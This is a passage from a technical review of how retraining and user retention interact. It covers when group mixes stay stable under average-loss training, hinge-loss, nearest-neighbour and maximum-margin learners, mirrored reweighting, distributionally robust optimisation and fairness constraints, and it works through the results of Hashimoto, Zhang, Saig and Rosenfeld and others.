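Stability also depends on the loss function. Hashimoto and colleagues replace squared error with absolute error, so that the model predicts the median instead of the mean. The median jumps to $+1$ or $-1$ as soon as one group is larger, so no retention function can make the even mix stable.

### Headcount and share

What happens to the losing group at $c = 1$? As A takes over, the prediction approaches $+1$ and A's loss approaches zero. Almost all of its users stay, so A gains nearly $n$ users every round without limit. B's loss approaches 4. Only $e^{-4}$ of its users, or 1.8%, stay for another round, and its headcount levels off at

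$$\frac{n}{1 - e^{-4}} \approx 1.02\,n .$$

B's share goes to zero even though its headcount doesn't. By the time A's headcount is 100 times its arrivals per round, B's share is about 1%. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the two groups' own means as the only other fixed points. This is right for the prediction and the shares, which approach a limit, but A's headcount has no fixed point because perfectly served users never leave.

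In practice, even satisfied users stop needing a product or switch phones. If 5% of users leave every round regardless of their loss, and the rest respond as before with $c = 1$, then A settles at about 15 times its arrivals per round and B at about 1.03 times. A ends up with 94% of the users, and B remains a stable minority of 6%.

Each group always has at least as many users as joined it in the latest round, and departures limit the total number of users. So in the long run, a group's share of users is at least its share of arrivals times the lowest departure rate of any group. If group B supplies 30% of arrivals and every group loses at least 5% of its users each round, B's long-run share is at least 1.5%.

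Auditing is easier with a steady flow of new users than in a closed population, where nobody is left to test once a group has gone. Because B speakers keep arriving, the developer can measure their errors and could collect enough recordings to train a separate model. But training to minimise average loss weights each group by its share of the training data, and the B speakers who arrive still get a recogniser built for accent A.

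Turnover can skew the mix even without retraining. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) studies a model where the quality of recommendations doesn't depend on who is using the system. Users differ both in the quality they get and in how readily they leave for other reasons. In one case, four types arrive in equal numbers. In each period, 1/16 of the most loyal type and 9/16 of the least loyal type leave, so the most loyal type ends up with nine times as many users as the least loyal. A skewed mix alone is therefore not evidence of the feedback loop.

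Ma also simulates a new algorithm that raises quality for the worse-served segment from 0.25 to 0.44 and lowers it for the other from 0.75 to 0.70. Average quality immediately rises from 0.625 to 0.637 but eventually falls to 0.611. The number of users also rises at first and stays above its old level until the seventh period, then settles about 3.5% below it. Users in the better-served segment leave slowly, so the losses take longer to appear than the gains, and a short trial would have made the new algorithm look better than the old one.

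### Why a gap keeps widening

Zhang and colleagues use the same equation but let the groups have different arrival rates and retention functions. Their results depend on a *monotonicity condition*, which requires that, for any two mixes, the one with more A users gives A higher retention and B lower retention.

Their Theorem 2 gives a large class of cases that satisfy this condition. In these cases, the developer trains on average loss, each group's retention falls as that same loss rises for the group, and the losses change whenever the mix does. The condition holds because of the trade-off behind the oracle result, in which A's loss never rises and B's never falls as A gains weight.

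Theorem 1 assumes that the initial mix equals the mix of arrivals and that both groups grow in the first round, as they do on a platform that starts almost empty. Under these assumptions, if A's retention is higher at the start, the gap widens as A's retention keeps rising and B's keeps falling. A's share also rises in every later round.

To see why, measure each group in units of its own arrivals, $x_k = N_k/n_k$. The equation becomes

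$$x_k^{t+1} = \nu_k\,x_k^t + 1 .$$

Both groups start with the same $x$. A keeps more of its users, so $x_A$ becomes larger than $x_B$, and by the monotonicity condition the difference in retention then grows. The newcomers, represented by the 1, move the mix back towards the mix of arrivals. But they make up a smaller part of A's headcount each round, and their effect is never large enough to reverse the change.

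Widening forever is not the same as exclusion. In the classification problems that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the ratio of the groups' headcounts approaches

$$\frac{N_A}{N_B} \to \frac{n_A}{n_B}\cdot\frac{1-\nu_B}{1-\nu_A},$$

with both retention rates taken at the limit. B's share goes to zero only if departures from A do. The two-point example at $c = 2$ illustrates how small the effect can be. If 51% of newcomers belong to A, its share climbs from 51% to about 52.7% and stops there. At $c = 1$, the same slight advantage would lead to exclusion.

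Theorem 1 also requires the population to start from the mix of arrivals. Otherwise, a group's share can fall even when the group is better served. Suppose newcomers at $c = 2$ are evenly split, but a promotion has raised A's share to 60%. A now has better predictions and higher retention, as the monotonicity condition requires. Its share still falls to about 57% after one round, because the evenly split arrivals lower it more than the difference in retention raises it.

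### When newcomers respond to quality

Saig and Rosenfeld point out that the stability guarantees of Hashimoto and colleagues rely on a "strong, balanced influx" of users who join regardless of performance. The main guarantee, which is for a robust training rule, requires each group's share of arrivals to exceed the minimum share that the rule protects. Saig and Rosenfeld make the opposite simplification, assuming that no outside force can prevent extinction. A product that comes preinstalled on phones is closer to the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, while one that spreads by invitation is closer to Saig and Rosenfeld's.

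Many products fall in between. For example, newcomers may tend to resemble existing users. In the extreme case, where newcomers exactly matched the current mix, high turnover would no longer help because newcomers would not dilute an imbalance. The multiplier in the two-point example would then be $1 + 2c\,e^{-c}$, which is above 1 for every positive $c$.

Newcomers might also read reviews and avoid a product that works badly for people like them. Even a weak response of this kind can make the even mix unstable again. At $c = 2$, this happens if a 1% increase in a group's loss reduces its arrivals by more than about 0.19%. The calculation is the same as before, except that quality now affects the eventual headcount through both arrivals and departures.

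Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, let the whole inflow depend on quality. Each group's headcount moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a target in every round:

$$N_k^{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,N_k^t + \eta\,\bar N_k(\text{satisfaction}).$$

This is equivalent to a model in which a constant fraction $\eta$ of users leaves and the number of newcomers depends on satisfaction. In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, quality affects departures but not arrivals. With satisfaction affecting arrivals instead, turnover would no longer determine whether the even mix is stable in the two-point example. The even mix would be unstable whenever a 1% reduction in loss raised a group's target by more than 0.5%, and a larger $\eta$ would only make the imbalance grow faster.

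Kiyohara and colleagues study a platform that matches groups of viewers with groups of content providers, rather than a classifier retrained on its users. In their model, viewers benefit when there are more providers to choose from. They prove that headcounts always converge if $\eta$ is small enough, although there may be several equilibria. Some of these can be polarised, with a few large groups and the rest small, particularly if the platform concentrates exposure on a few groups of providers. In one simulation, showing viewers whatever pleased them most at the time drove providers away, and in the long run viewers were worse off than with random recommendations.

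Shashidhar and colleagues include a recommender that learns from its users, and each group's arrival rate depends on the recommender's accuracy for that group. The rate rises when the recommender is right for more than half of the group's users and falls otherwise, however well it serves the other group. A group's arrival rate can therefore rise even when its accuracy is below average, whereas under the replicator equation its share would fall. They prove that the two groups can never both drop out. If the average features of the two groups point in sufficiently different directions, the recommender can tell the groups apart and keeps both at any mix.

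When the groups are harder to tell apart, the niche group starts to leave once the majority's share of potential users exceeds a threshold, which changes with the arrival rates. In one simulation, each group makes up half of the potential users and starts at half its maximum arrival rate. The threshold is initially 53%, so both rates rise. But the majority's rate rises faster, which shifts the recommender in its favour. By the time the majority's rate reaches about 0.60 and the niche group's about 0.51, the threshold has fallen to 49%. The recommender is now wrong for more than half of the niche users, so their arrival rate starts to fall and eventually reaches zero.

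## Proofs that imperfect learning can hold two groups together

A learner's errors can keep a mix of groups stable even when no users arrive from outside. An oracle learner can't do this, because it maximises the same accuracy that makes users stay. Real learners minimise a proxy for accuracy, reproduce mistakes in the labels, and train on a limited number of examples. Saig and Rosenfeld give an example of this stability for each imperfection.

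In all three examples, groups A and B are mirror images, and the same classifier is ideal for both. An oracle learner would choose that classifier at every mix, so every mix would be a neutral equilibrium. Any movement towards or away from an even split therefore comes from the learner's errors.

### A bias towards the commoner label

The inputs in this example are numbers between −1 and 1. In both groups, inputs above zero are positive and inputs below zero are negative, so a threshold at zero makes no mistakes. The groups differ in where their examples lie. In the version that Saig and Rosenfeld plot, 75% of A's examples are negative, and most of these are far from zero. The other 25% are positive and close to zero. B has the reverse pattern, with many positives far from zero and fewer negatives close to it.

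The learner is a support vector machine that gives each input a score $wx + b$ and predicts the sign of the score. Its threshold is therefore at $-b/w$. It chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\lambda w^2 + \text{average of } \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y(wx+b)\bigr),$$

where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The average is the *hinge loss*, a *surrogate loss*, meaning an easier-to-optimise stand-in for the count of errors. An example has zero hinge loss only if its score is on the correct side by at least 1. The first term is the regularisation penalty.

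If $w$ is at most 1 and $b = 0$, no score lies beyond $\pm 1$, so even correctly classified examples far from the threshold still add to the loss. Lowering $b$ slightly then reduces the loss of every negative example and increases the loss of every positive one by the same amount. Only the number of examples with each label matters. If $q$ is A's share, the slope of the loss $L$ is

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\right|_{b=0} = P(y=-1) - P(y=+1) = q - \tfrac12 .$$

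At an even mix, the two labels are equally common and the slope is zero. The threshold can stay at zero, where both groups get 100% accuracy. When A is alone, the slope is positive, so the learner lowers $b$ and the threshold moves to the right. The learner then mislabels some positive examples.

The same slope determines what happens after a small disturbance. If A grows, negative labels become more common and the threshold moves right, to some $t > 0$. The classifier now mislabels the positive examples between 0 and $t$. A's positives crowd into this interval, while most of B's lie further out. The error rates are

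$$\text{A's error} = \frac{t}{2} - \frac{t^2}{4}, \qquad \text{B's error} = \frac{3t^2}{4}.$$

| Threshold | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 89.1% | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| 0.75 | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |

For small shifts, A's growth reduces A's accuracy more than B's, so A's share falls back. But once the threshold passes 0.5, it cuts into B's main class, and further growth by A harms B more.

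Saig and Rosenfeld's proof has a gap at this step. It assumes both that $w$ is below 1 and that a small change in the mix moves $b$ only slightly, and these assumptions conflict here. When $w$ is below 1, the loss is linear in $b$ between $-(1-w)$ and $1-w$, so even the smallest excess of negative labels moves $b$ to the end of this range, and the threshold jumps to at least $(1-w)/w$. At $w = 0.5$ this bound is 1, so the classifier labels everyone negative. A would then have 75% accuracy and B 25%, and A would take over.

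The theorem is only that suitable distributions exist, and choosing a weaker penalty can repair it. If $w$ is between 1 and 2 at the even mix, the loss is a curved function of $b$ and the threshold moves smoothly in the direction required for the proof.

### Three, one and five equilibria

When $w$ is above 1, only examples within a distance $m = 1/w$ of the threshold influence its position. The slope at $b = 0$ becomes

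$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\right|_{b=0} = (2q-1)\,m\,\bigl(m - \tfrac12\bigr),$$

which equals the earlier slope when $m = 1$. It changes sign at $m = 1/2$. Over a wide range, A has more negatives than positives, but very close to zero its crowded positives outnumber its negatives. A learner that considers only these nearby examples treats A as a mostly positive group.

Saig and Rosenfeld vary the regularisation and find three, one and five equilibria. At a strength of 10, the even mix is an unstable equilibrium between two stable single-group populations. Here the penalty is weak, $w$ is large, and the slope has reversed. When A grows, the threshold moves left, into the interval where B's rare negatives are concentrated. This harms B more than A, so A keeps growing.

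At 100, the even mix is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is stable. At 1,000, there are five equilibria. Small imbalances still correct themselves, but training on a population that is almost all A pushes the threshold past 0.5, so B can no longer invade.

These three strengths must be on a different scale from the printed objective. With the hinge loss averaged over examples, even $\lambda = 10$ would limit $w$ to about 0.03 at the even mix, and at any uneven mix everyone would get the more common label. On the printed scale, the number of equilibria changes from three to one at about $\lambda = 0.026$ and from one to five at about 0.097. At about 0.44, the even mix becomes unstable again and the number of equilibria falls to three. So stronger regularisation first creates a stable mix, then shrinks the range of starting points that lead to it, and finally makes it unstable.

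Shashidhar and colleagues also find that stronger regularisation narrows the range of group proportions at which both groups stay in their two-group recommender, which minimises squared error.

### One group's data as a regulariser for the other

Saig and Rosenfeld interpret the hinge-loss result as one group acting as a regulariser for the other. The training objective explains why. At A's share $q$, the learner minimises

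$$q L_A + (1-q) L_B + \lambda w^2,$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the groups' hinge losses. Dividing by $q$ doesn't change which classifier is best, and gives

$$L_A + \frac{1-q}{q}\,L_B + \frac{\lambda}{q}\,w^2 .$$

For A, this looks like training on its own data with B's loss added as a penalty. The penalty discourages classifiers that exploit the shortage of positive labels in A's data. Its weight is 1 when the groups are the same size and 1/4 when A has 80% of the users.

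Developers normally set the weight of a penalty, but here users set it by joining and leaving. As A grows, B's data counts for less and A's bias returns. Similarly, an earlier version of Saig and Rosenfeld's paper explains that when a group grows slightly, it loses more from the other group's decline than it gains from its own growth.

A penalty can improve A's accuracy only if training on A alone leaves room for improvement. An oracle learner trained on A already makes as few errors on A as its class of classifiers allows, so adding B's data can't help A.

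A surrogate loss alone isn't enough to produce this effect. In the model of Shashidhar and colleagues, all members of a group have the same label. They give conditions under which raising the majority's share always shifts the scores in the majority's favour. The majority's accuracy then rises and the niche group's falls, even though the learner minimises squared error instead of the count of mistakes. Neither group's data corrects a bias that the other would suffer if the learner trained on that other group alone.

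### Nearest neighbours and wrong labels

In the nearest-neighbour example, the two classes form well-separated clusters of inputs. Each group has 80% of its examples in one main class, and 20% of the labels on those examples are wrong. This class is positive for A and negative for B. Each group's other labels are correct.

At A's share $q$, the fraction of wrong training labels in the positive cluster is

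$$a_+ = \frac{0.16\,q}{0.2 + 0.6\,q}.$$

The numerator counts A's wrong labels, and the denominator counts all examples in the cluster. Replacing $q$ with $1-q$ gives $a_-$, the fraction in the negative cluster. When A is alone, $a_+$ is 20% and no labels in the negative cluster are wrong. At the even mix, both fractions are 16%.

A classifier that copies one neighbour makes the wrong prediction with probability $e(a) = a$. One that takes a majority vote among three neighbours does so when at least two of them have wrong labels, so $e(a) = 3a^2 - 2a^3$. Putting these numbers into Saig and Rosenfeld's formula gives

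$$\mathrm{acc}_A = 0.8\,\bigl[\,0.8\,(1-e(a_+)) + 0.2\,e(a_+)\,\bigr] + 0.2\,\bigl(1-e(a_-)\bigr).$$

The bracket has two terms because test labels in A's main cluster are also wrong 20% of the time. A correct prediction therefore matches the recorded label 80% of the time, and a wrong one matches it 20% of the time. Swapping $a_+$ and $a_-$ gives B's accuracy.

With one neighbour and only group A present, the bracket is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, so A's accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.68 + 0.2 = 0.744$. The table gives the accuracy for A alone, for a rare B user and for both groups at the even mix, first against the recorded labels and then against the correct ones.

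| Neighbours | A alone | Rare B | Even mix | A alone, correct labels | Rare B, correct labels | Even mix, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4% | 80.0% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 81.9% | 79.3% | 91.7% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 81.2% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Very many | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When a nearest-neighbour classifier uses one, three or five neighbours, a rare group gets higher accuracy than the majority, and an even mix of the two groups is stable. If accuracy is scored against recorded labels, coexistence is competitive with one neighbour and mutualistic with three or five. The advantage with three neighbours is only a third of a percentage point.

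Voting helps because it produces more errors when wrong labels are concentrated in one cluster than when they are spread out. In both A's data alone and the even mixture, 16% of all labels are wrong, but they are all in one cluster when A is alone and spread over two in the mixture. A vote among three turns 20% wrong labels into 10.4% wrong predictions, but 16% wrong labels into 6.9%. A's errors in its main cluster therefore fall by more than a third. This outweighs the new errors in the negative cluster, where A has only a fifth of its examples.

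With a single neighbour, errors rise in direct proportion to the share of wrong labels, so spreading those labels gives no such benefit. A's true error rate is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 16\%$ alone and also 16% in the even mix. Coexistence looks competitive only because Saig and Rosenfeld score predictions against the recorded labels, which may be wrong in A's noisy cluster. Avoiding a wrong prediction there therefore gains only 0.6 of a point on average, while an extra wrong prediction in the clean cluster loses a full point.

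Which score matters depends on what the noise represents. If annotators mistyped some transcripts, speakers will still judge the recogniser against the words they said. But if the label is whether a user clicks on a recommendation, and some clicks are unpredictable, the noisy outcome is what the user experiences.

The choice between recorded and correct labels also affects when a stable mix exists. Saig and Rosenfeld show that, with one neighbour and recorded labels, noise must be below $1 - 1/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the share of each group's examples in its main cluster. For $\beta = 0.8$, the limit is 37.5%. Against correct labels, any noise level below 50% gives a stable even mix if $\beta$ is above one half. When $\beta$ is one half, both groups are equally exposed to each cluster's errors, so the classifier can't favour the rarer group.

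### A few examples at the edge

The last example has no label noise, and the learner is limited only by a small dataset. Half of A's examples are negative and all lie just below zero, at $-\varepsilon$. The other half are positive and spread evenly over an interval of length 1 that starts at $\varepsilon$. B is again the mirror image, with all its positives at $\varepsilon$ and its negatives spread out on the left.

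The learner is a *maximum-margin classifier*, which puts its threshold halfway between the rightmost negative and the leftmost positive in the training data. Suppose it trains on $n$ examples from A. The rightmost negative marks exactly where the negatives end, but the leftmost positive is only the nearest of about $n/2$ points scattered across an interval. On average, that point is about $2/n$ from the true start of the interval, so the threshold is about $1/n$ too far to the right. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/n$, the expected error is about $1/(2n)$. With 100 examples, accuracy on A is about 99.5%.

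When both groups are present, a single positive example from B shows exactly where the positives begin, and a single negative from A shows where the negatives end. With one of each, the threshold is exactly at zero and both groups get perfect accuracy. At an even mix, each kind makes up a quarter of the data. The probability that either is missing is at most

$$2\left(\tfrac34\right)^n .$$

Saig and Rosenfeld prove that coexistence is mutualistic for any dataset of at least 21 examples, with $\varepsilon$ below $1/(2n)$. A group on its own must double its data to halve its error, while at the even mix the bound on error halves with every 2.4 additional examples.

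However, a rare group can't grow. If the training set contains only A's examples, the threshold almost always lies to the right of $\varepsilon$, which puts every positive example from B on the wrong side. B's accuracy is then about 50%, compared with 99.5% for A. In general, the smaller group is more likely to have no examples in the sample where they are needed, so the larger group gets higher accuracy and the even mix is unstable.

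This matters less when the minority is larger. With 100 training examples, B's accuracy is about 70% when B makes up 1% of the users, 96% at 5%, and 99.7% at 10%. At 30%, the difference between the groups is tiny. With the request and invitation rates of the speech example, B's share would take about 20,000 years to fall from 30% to 29%, and chance arrivals and departures would change the mix long before then.

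In an earlier version of the paper, Saig and Rosenfeld conjecture that it is generally hard to obtain stability from the statistics of small samples alone.

### Why mutual benefit doesn't imply stability

Mutual benefit depends on one group's accuracy under two classifiers, one trained with the other group's data and one without, while stability depends on both groups' accuracy under the same classifier.

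The hinge-loss row below uses a penalty of about 0.074 on the printed scale, which puts the threshold at 0.25 when A is alone. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is measured against recorded labels, and the maximum-margin classifier is trained on 100 examples.

| Learner | A alone | Rare B | Both at the even mix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 89.1% | 95.3% | 100% | stable, mutualistic |
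| One neighbour | 74.4% | 80.0% | 73.1% | stable, competitive |
| Three neighbours | 79.0% | 81.9% | 79.3% | stable, mutualistic |
| Maximum margin | 99.5% | about 50% | almost 100% | unstable, mutualistic |

With the maximum-margin classifier, both groups would lose accuracy if either disappeared, yet users' individual responses to accuracy push the population toward losing one of them. With the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, a rare group benefits from growing at first because of the other group's clean labels, but its own wrong labels then spread to the cluster that used to be clean.

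### What has to be complementary

Two groups benefit each other only if each group's data corrects an error that the learner would make if trained on the other group alone. Group B supplies labels that are rare in group A, clean examples where A's are noisy, or the exact boundary that A's scattered examples leave uncertain. More data like A's own wouldn't correct these errors.

Stability also requires that the error that returns when A grows harm A more than B. A's wrong labels do this because they affect the positive cluster, which contains 80% of A's examples but only 20% of B's. In the maximum-margin example, by contrast, a shortage of B's data raises A's error by half a percentage point and B's by fifty.

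The groups must also largely agree about the correct labels. In the constructions they agree completely, which is why they share an ideal classifier. To test how much disagreement is possible in the nearest-neighbour example, suppose a fraction $c$ of each group's examples falls in a third cluster, where the correct label is positive for A and negative for B. With one neighbour, an A user there gets the right prediction with probability $q$ and a B user with probability $1-q$, so each group benefits from its own growth. The even mix becomes unstable once $c$ exceeds about 3.5% if predictions are judged against recorded labels, or about 7% if they are judged against correct labels.

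Accents could partly meet these conditions and partly violate them. Recordings from B speakers might contain clear examples of words that A speakers rarely say, which would help the recogniser with both accents. But if the same sound means one word in accent A and another in accent B, and the recogniser can't distinguish the accents, the groups compete over its label. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that some distributions give stable coexistence, but they don't estimate how often real groups resemble them.

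Better learning would also remove the effect. With many neighbours, voting eliminates the label noise, and with enough data, the maximum-margin threshold approaches zero whichever group supplies the examples. In the hinge-loss case, a developer who tuned the penalty to maximise accuracy on A alone could reach 100% at about $\lambda = 0.026$. The threshold would then be zero for every mix, and both groups would get perfect accuracy. Every mix would be a neutral equilibrium, so the even mix would no longer be stable, but neither group would be driven out.

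## Training rules designed to keep a group mix stable

Relying on a learner's errors to keep two groups together is unreliable, since any improvement to the learner could separate them. Developers can instead change the training rule by giving the groups new weights, training for the worst case over nearby populations, or requiring the classifier to treat the groups equally in some respect. These rules differ in how much the developer has to know, and some work only if new users keep arriving.

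### Training on the mirror image of the current mix

A mix $p^*$ at which an oracle learner would serve all groups equally well is normally an unstable equilibrium. To stabilize it, Saig and Rosenfeld propose training as if the mix were $2p^* - p$ when it is really $p$, which reflects $p$ across $p^*$. For example, if the target is an even split between two groups and group A has grown to 60%, the learner trains as if A made up 40%.

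For two groups, the new rule changes the replicator equation to

$$\dot p = \lambda\alpha\,p(1-p)\,V'(2p^* - p).$$

As before, $V'$ is A's accuracy minus B's, and it is negative below $p^*$ and positive above it. When $p$ is above $p^*$, its mirror image is below $p^*$, where $V'$ is negative, so A shrinks. In the two-point example, where A users have the value $+1$ and B users $-1$, the prediction at 60% A changes from 0.2 to −0.2. A's loss rises from 0.64 to 1.44, and B's falls from 1.44 to 0.64. Small deviations from the even mix now shrink at the same rate as they grew before.

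To train on the mirrored mix, the developer gives each example from group $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{2p^*_k - p_k}{p_k},$$

because the group's weighted share is then $p_k w_k = 2p^*_k - p_k$. With a 60/40 mix and an even target, the weights are $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ for A and $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ for B. Saig and Rosenfeld print this fraction upside down. Their version would give A the weight 1.5, so A would count for 77% of the training data and take over even faster. Their proof uses the mirrored mix directly, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

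The mirrored mix is valid only if no group exceeds twice its target share. This is always true for two groups with an even target. With a target of 80/20, the rule gives B a negative weight once B exceeds 40%. A developer could avoid this by training at $p^* + \gamma(p^* - p)$ with a smaller step $\gamma$. For the 80/20 target, any $\gamma$ up to 0.25 always gives a valid mix.

The developer also has to know $p^*$. If the true equilibrium is 50% but the developer believes it is 55%, full mirroring makes the mix settle at 60%, because at that point the learner trains as if group A made up 50% of the data. The mix is then 10 points from the true equilibrium, twice the developer's error. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the mix settles at 75%, which is off by five times the developer's error.

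Infrequent retraining can also make the group mix swing more widely each round. In a closed population where a fraction $e^{-c \times \text{loss}}$ of users stays each round, one round of mirrored training multiplies a small imbalance in the two-point example by $1 - 2c$. If $c$ is above 1, which means that fewer than 37% of users stay each round when the mix is even, each correction overshoots the even mix by more than the original imbalance.

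The proof covers only oracle learners, but with two groups the same argument works for any learner whose accuracy curves cross in the unstable direction, including the maximum-margin classifier that serves both groups best at an even mix. With three or more groups, an imperfect learner may have an equilibrium that is stable in some directions and unstable in others. Mirroring would stabilize the unstable directions but destabilize the stable ones.

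Weights may also have no effect on a large neural network, because a network that can fit every training example can do so whatever the weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that, in wide networks and overparameterised linear models, a broad class of reweighting methods produces nearly the same model as average-loss training. The group mix would then change as if the developer had not used weights. *Contextures* (2025) concludes that reweighting needs strong regularisation, early stopping or a different loss function to work. The developer can instead change the training set, for example by leaving out some of A's examples.

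### Training for the worst nearby population

Mirroring requires a group label for every user, which a speech recogniser's developer may not have. Hashimoto and colleagues propose a rule that needs only a lower bound $a$ on the share of the smallest group. Their method, *distributionally robust optimisation*, chooses the model $\theta$ with the lowest value of

$$R(\theta) = \max_{Q:\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}], \qquad D(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

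Here $P$ is the distribution of current data and $Q$ is a reweighted version of it. The ratio $dQ/dP$ is the weight that $Q$ gives each example, and the divergence $D$ measures how far these weights are from 1. The model therefore has to perform well on every reweighted population within the radius $r$.

Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius to $r = (1/a - 1)^2$, where $a$ is the smallest group's share of users. This makes the set large enough to include a population consisting of any one group, so no group's loss can exceed the worst-case loss $R(\theta)$, even if nobody has identified the group. If the smallest group has 20% of users, the radius is 16.

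A group with share $\alpha$ is at most $1/\alpha - 1$ away from the full population, because reweighting to that group multiplies an example's weight by at most $1/\alpha$. A radius of 4 is therefore enough to protect a group with a 20% share. A radius of 16 protects every subset containing at least 5.9% of the data, which makes the rule more cautious than necessary.

The developer doesn't need to search over populations. For a given model, the worst case equals the minimum over a cutoff $\eta$ of

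$$\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\max(0,\ \text{loss} - \eta)^2\bigr]} + \eta .$$

Examples with losses below $\eta$ have no influence, and the others get weight in proportion to how far they exceed it. (The original paper has $1 + 2r$ under the first root. This belongs to a definition of $D$ with an extra factor of one half, and makes the bound looser but still valid.)

In the two-point example, the worst nearby population consists entirely of whichever group has the higher loss. The rule therefore predicts 0, and both groups have a loss of 1. With a radius of 16, the rule keeps predicting 0 until the smaller group falls below about 1.5% of users.

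The stability result uses the model with retained users and newcomers. Suppose group $k$ has more than a share $a$ of the users and supplies a share $\beta_k > a$ of the arrivals. Suppose also that no group keeps more than a fraction $\nu_{\max}$ of its users per round, and that the total number of users is no higher than this retention rate could sustain. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that group $k$ stays above $a$ if the fraction of its users who leave each round is at most

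$$(1-\nu_{\max})\,\frac{\beta_k}{a}.$$

For example, if the best-served group loses 5% of its users per round, a group that supplies 30% of arrivals can lose up to 7.5% of its own and still make up more than 20% of all users. A model with a low enough worst-case loss guarantees this, but such a model may not exist, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

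Another simulation uses the two clusters of points that average-loss training drove apart. When arrivals were equal, robust training kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when one cluster supplied only 1% of the data, accuracy on that cluster was 75%.

### Outliers and missing group labels

A high loss can mean that a user belongs to a badly served group or that someone mislabelled the recording. Robust training gives the example more weight in either case. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Robust training was less accurate than average-loss training, and its accuracy jumped up and down from one pass through the data to the next. The researchers then removed the 1,000 training examples with the highest losses, out of 5,049, and robust training became stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining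 labels, the problem returned, while average-loss training was barely affected.

Their remedy is to discard a small fraction of each batch with the highest losses before applying the robust rule. They compared the methods on COMPAS, on photographs labelled by hair colour (CelebA) and on online comments labelled for toxicity (CivilComments). Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst-served group:

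| Dataset | Average-loss training | Robust training | Robust training with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3% / 68.8% | 67.9% / 67.3% | 69.6% / 69.2% |
| CelebA | 95.0% / 53.9% | 83.9% / 67.8% | 82.2% / 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 92.0% / 64.6% | 90.1% / 65.6% | 90.1% / 67.2% |

On CelebA, robust training raises accuracy for the worst-served group by 14 points but lowers average accuracy by 11 points, and filtering adds little to this. Filtering helps more with a related rule that trains only on the worst-predicted fraction of the data, raising worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 66.4% to 72.2%.

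These results still depend on group labels, because Zhai and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose among the trained models. They found this choice very hard without labels. The theoretical radius was also a poor guide. The smallest CelebA group has about 0.8% of the examples, but filtered training worked best with $a$ set to 25%.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that divergences of this kind can amplify outliers even when a method tries to filter them. They instead limit how far $Q$ may move the data points, and estimate averages with a method that tolerates corrupted examples. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data is corrupt, their error is of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for a class of linear models. But the required radius now depends on how far apart the groups' data lie, so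 the developer can no longer work it out from a bound on the smallest share.

Other methods look for badly served users more selectively. *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024) describes some that train a second network to find the examples on which the classifier does worst, and others that guess the groups by clustering. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) weights each example by its influence on the worst-case objective, and again needs an assumed group size. None of these methods guarantees equal retention. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, reports mixed evidence on whether improving worst-case performance also narrows the differences between groups.

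### Fairness constraints and the reasons users leave

Zhang and colleagues study constraints on a classifier that accepts people whose score is above a threshold. Each group may have its own threshold, and the developer minimises average error subject to one of four requirements:

| Constraint | What must be the same for both groups |
|---|---|
| Shared threshold | the score needed for acceptance |
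| Equal opportunity | the acceptance rate among people who should be rejected |
| Statistical parity | the acceptance rate among everyone |
| Equal loss | the error rate |

Equal opportunity more often refers to the acceptance rate among people who should be accepted, but Zhang and colleagues note that the analysis is essentially the same. They prove that when errors make users leave, a shared threshold, equal opportunity and statistical parity can all widen the gap in retention from round to round. Each constraint ties the two groups' thresholds together, so raising one raises the other and the developer has only one quantity to choose. If different values serve the two groups best, the choice moves towards the value that is best for the larger group.

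A constraint can even create a new conflict. Suppose an app predicts whether users have a medical condition, and each user's score is the true probability that they have it. Group A's scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, and group B's between 0 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 is best for both groups and gives each an error rate of 28.75%, so neither group grows relative to the other, whatever the mix.

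Statistical parity requires the app to flag the same proportion of each group, so A's threshold must be 0.2 higher than B's. If A's share is $p$, the most accurate thresholds that satisfy this are $0.7 - 0.2p$ for A and $0.5 - 0.2p$ for B. They add $5(1-p)^2$ percentage points to A's error rate and $5p^2$ to B's. These losses are proportional to those in the two-point example, so the even mix is now unstable. Equal opportunity causes a similar conflict. A shared threshold is harmless here, but only because a given score means the same thing in both groups.

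Equal loss gives both groups the same retention rate if errors drive users away and both groups react to errors in the same way. The ratio between the groups then approaches their ratio among new arrivals. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, only the equal-loss constraint preserved that ratio. Under the other constraints, one group usually came to dominate, sometimes even when more of the new arrivals belonged to the other group.

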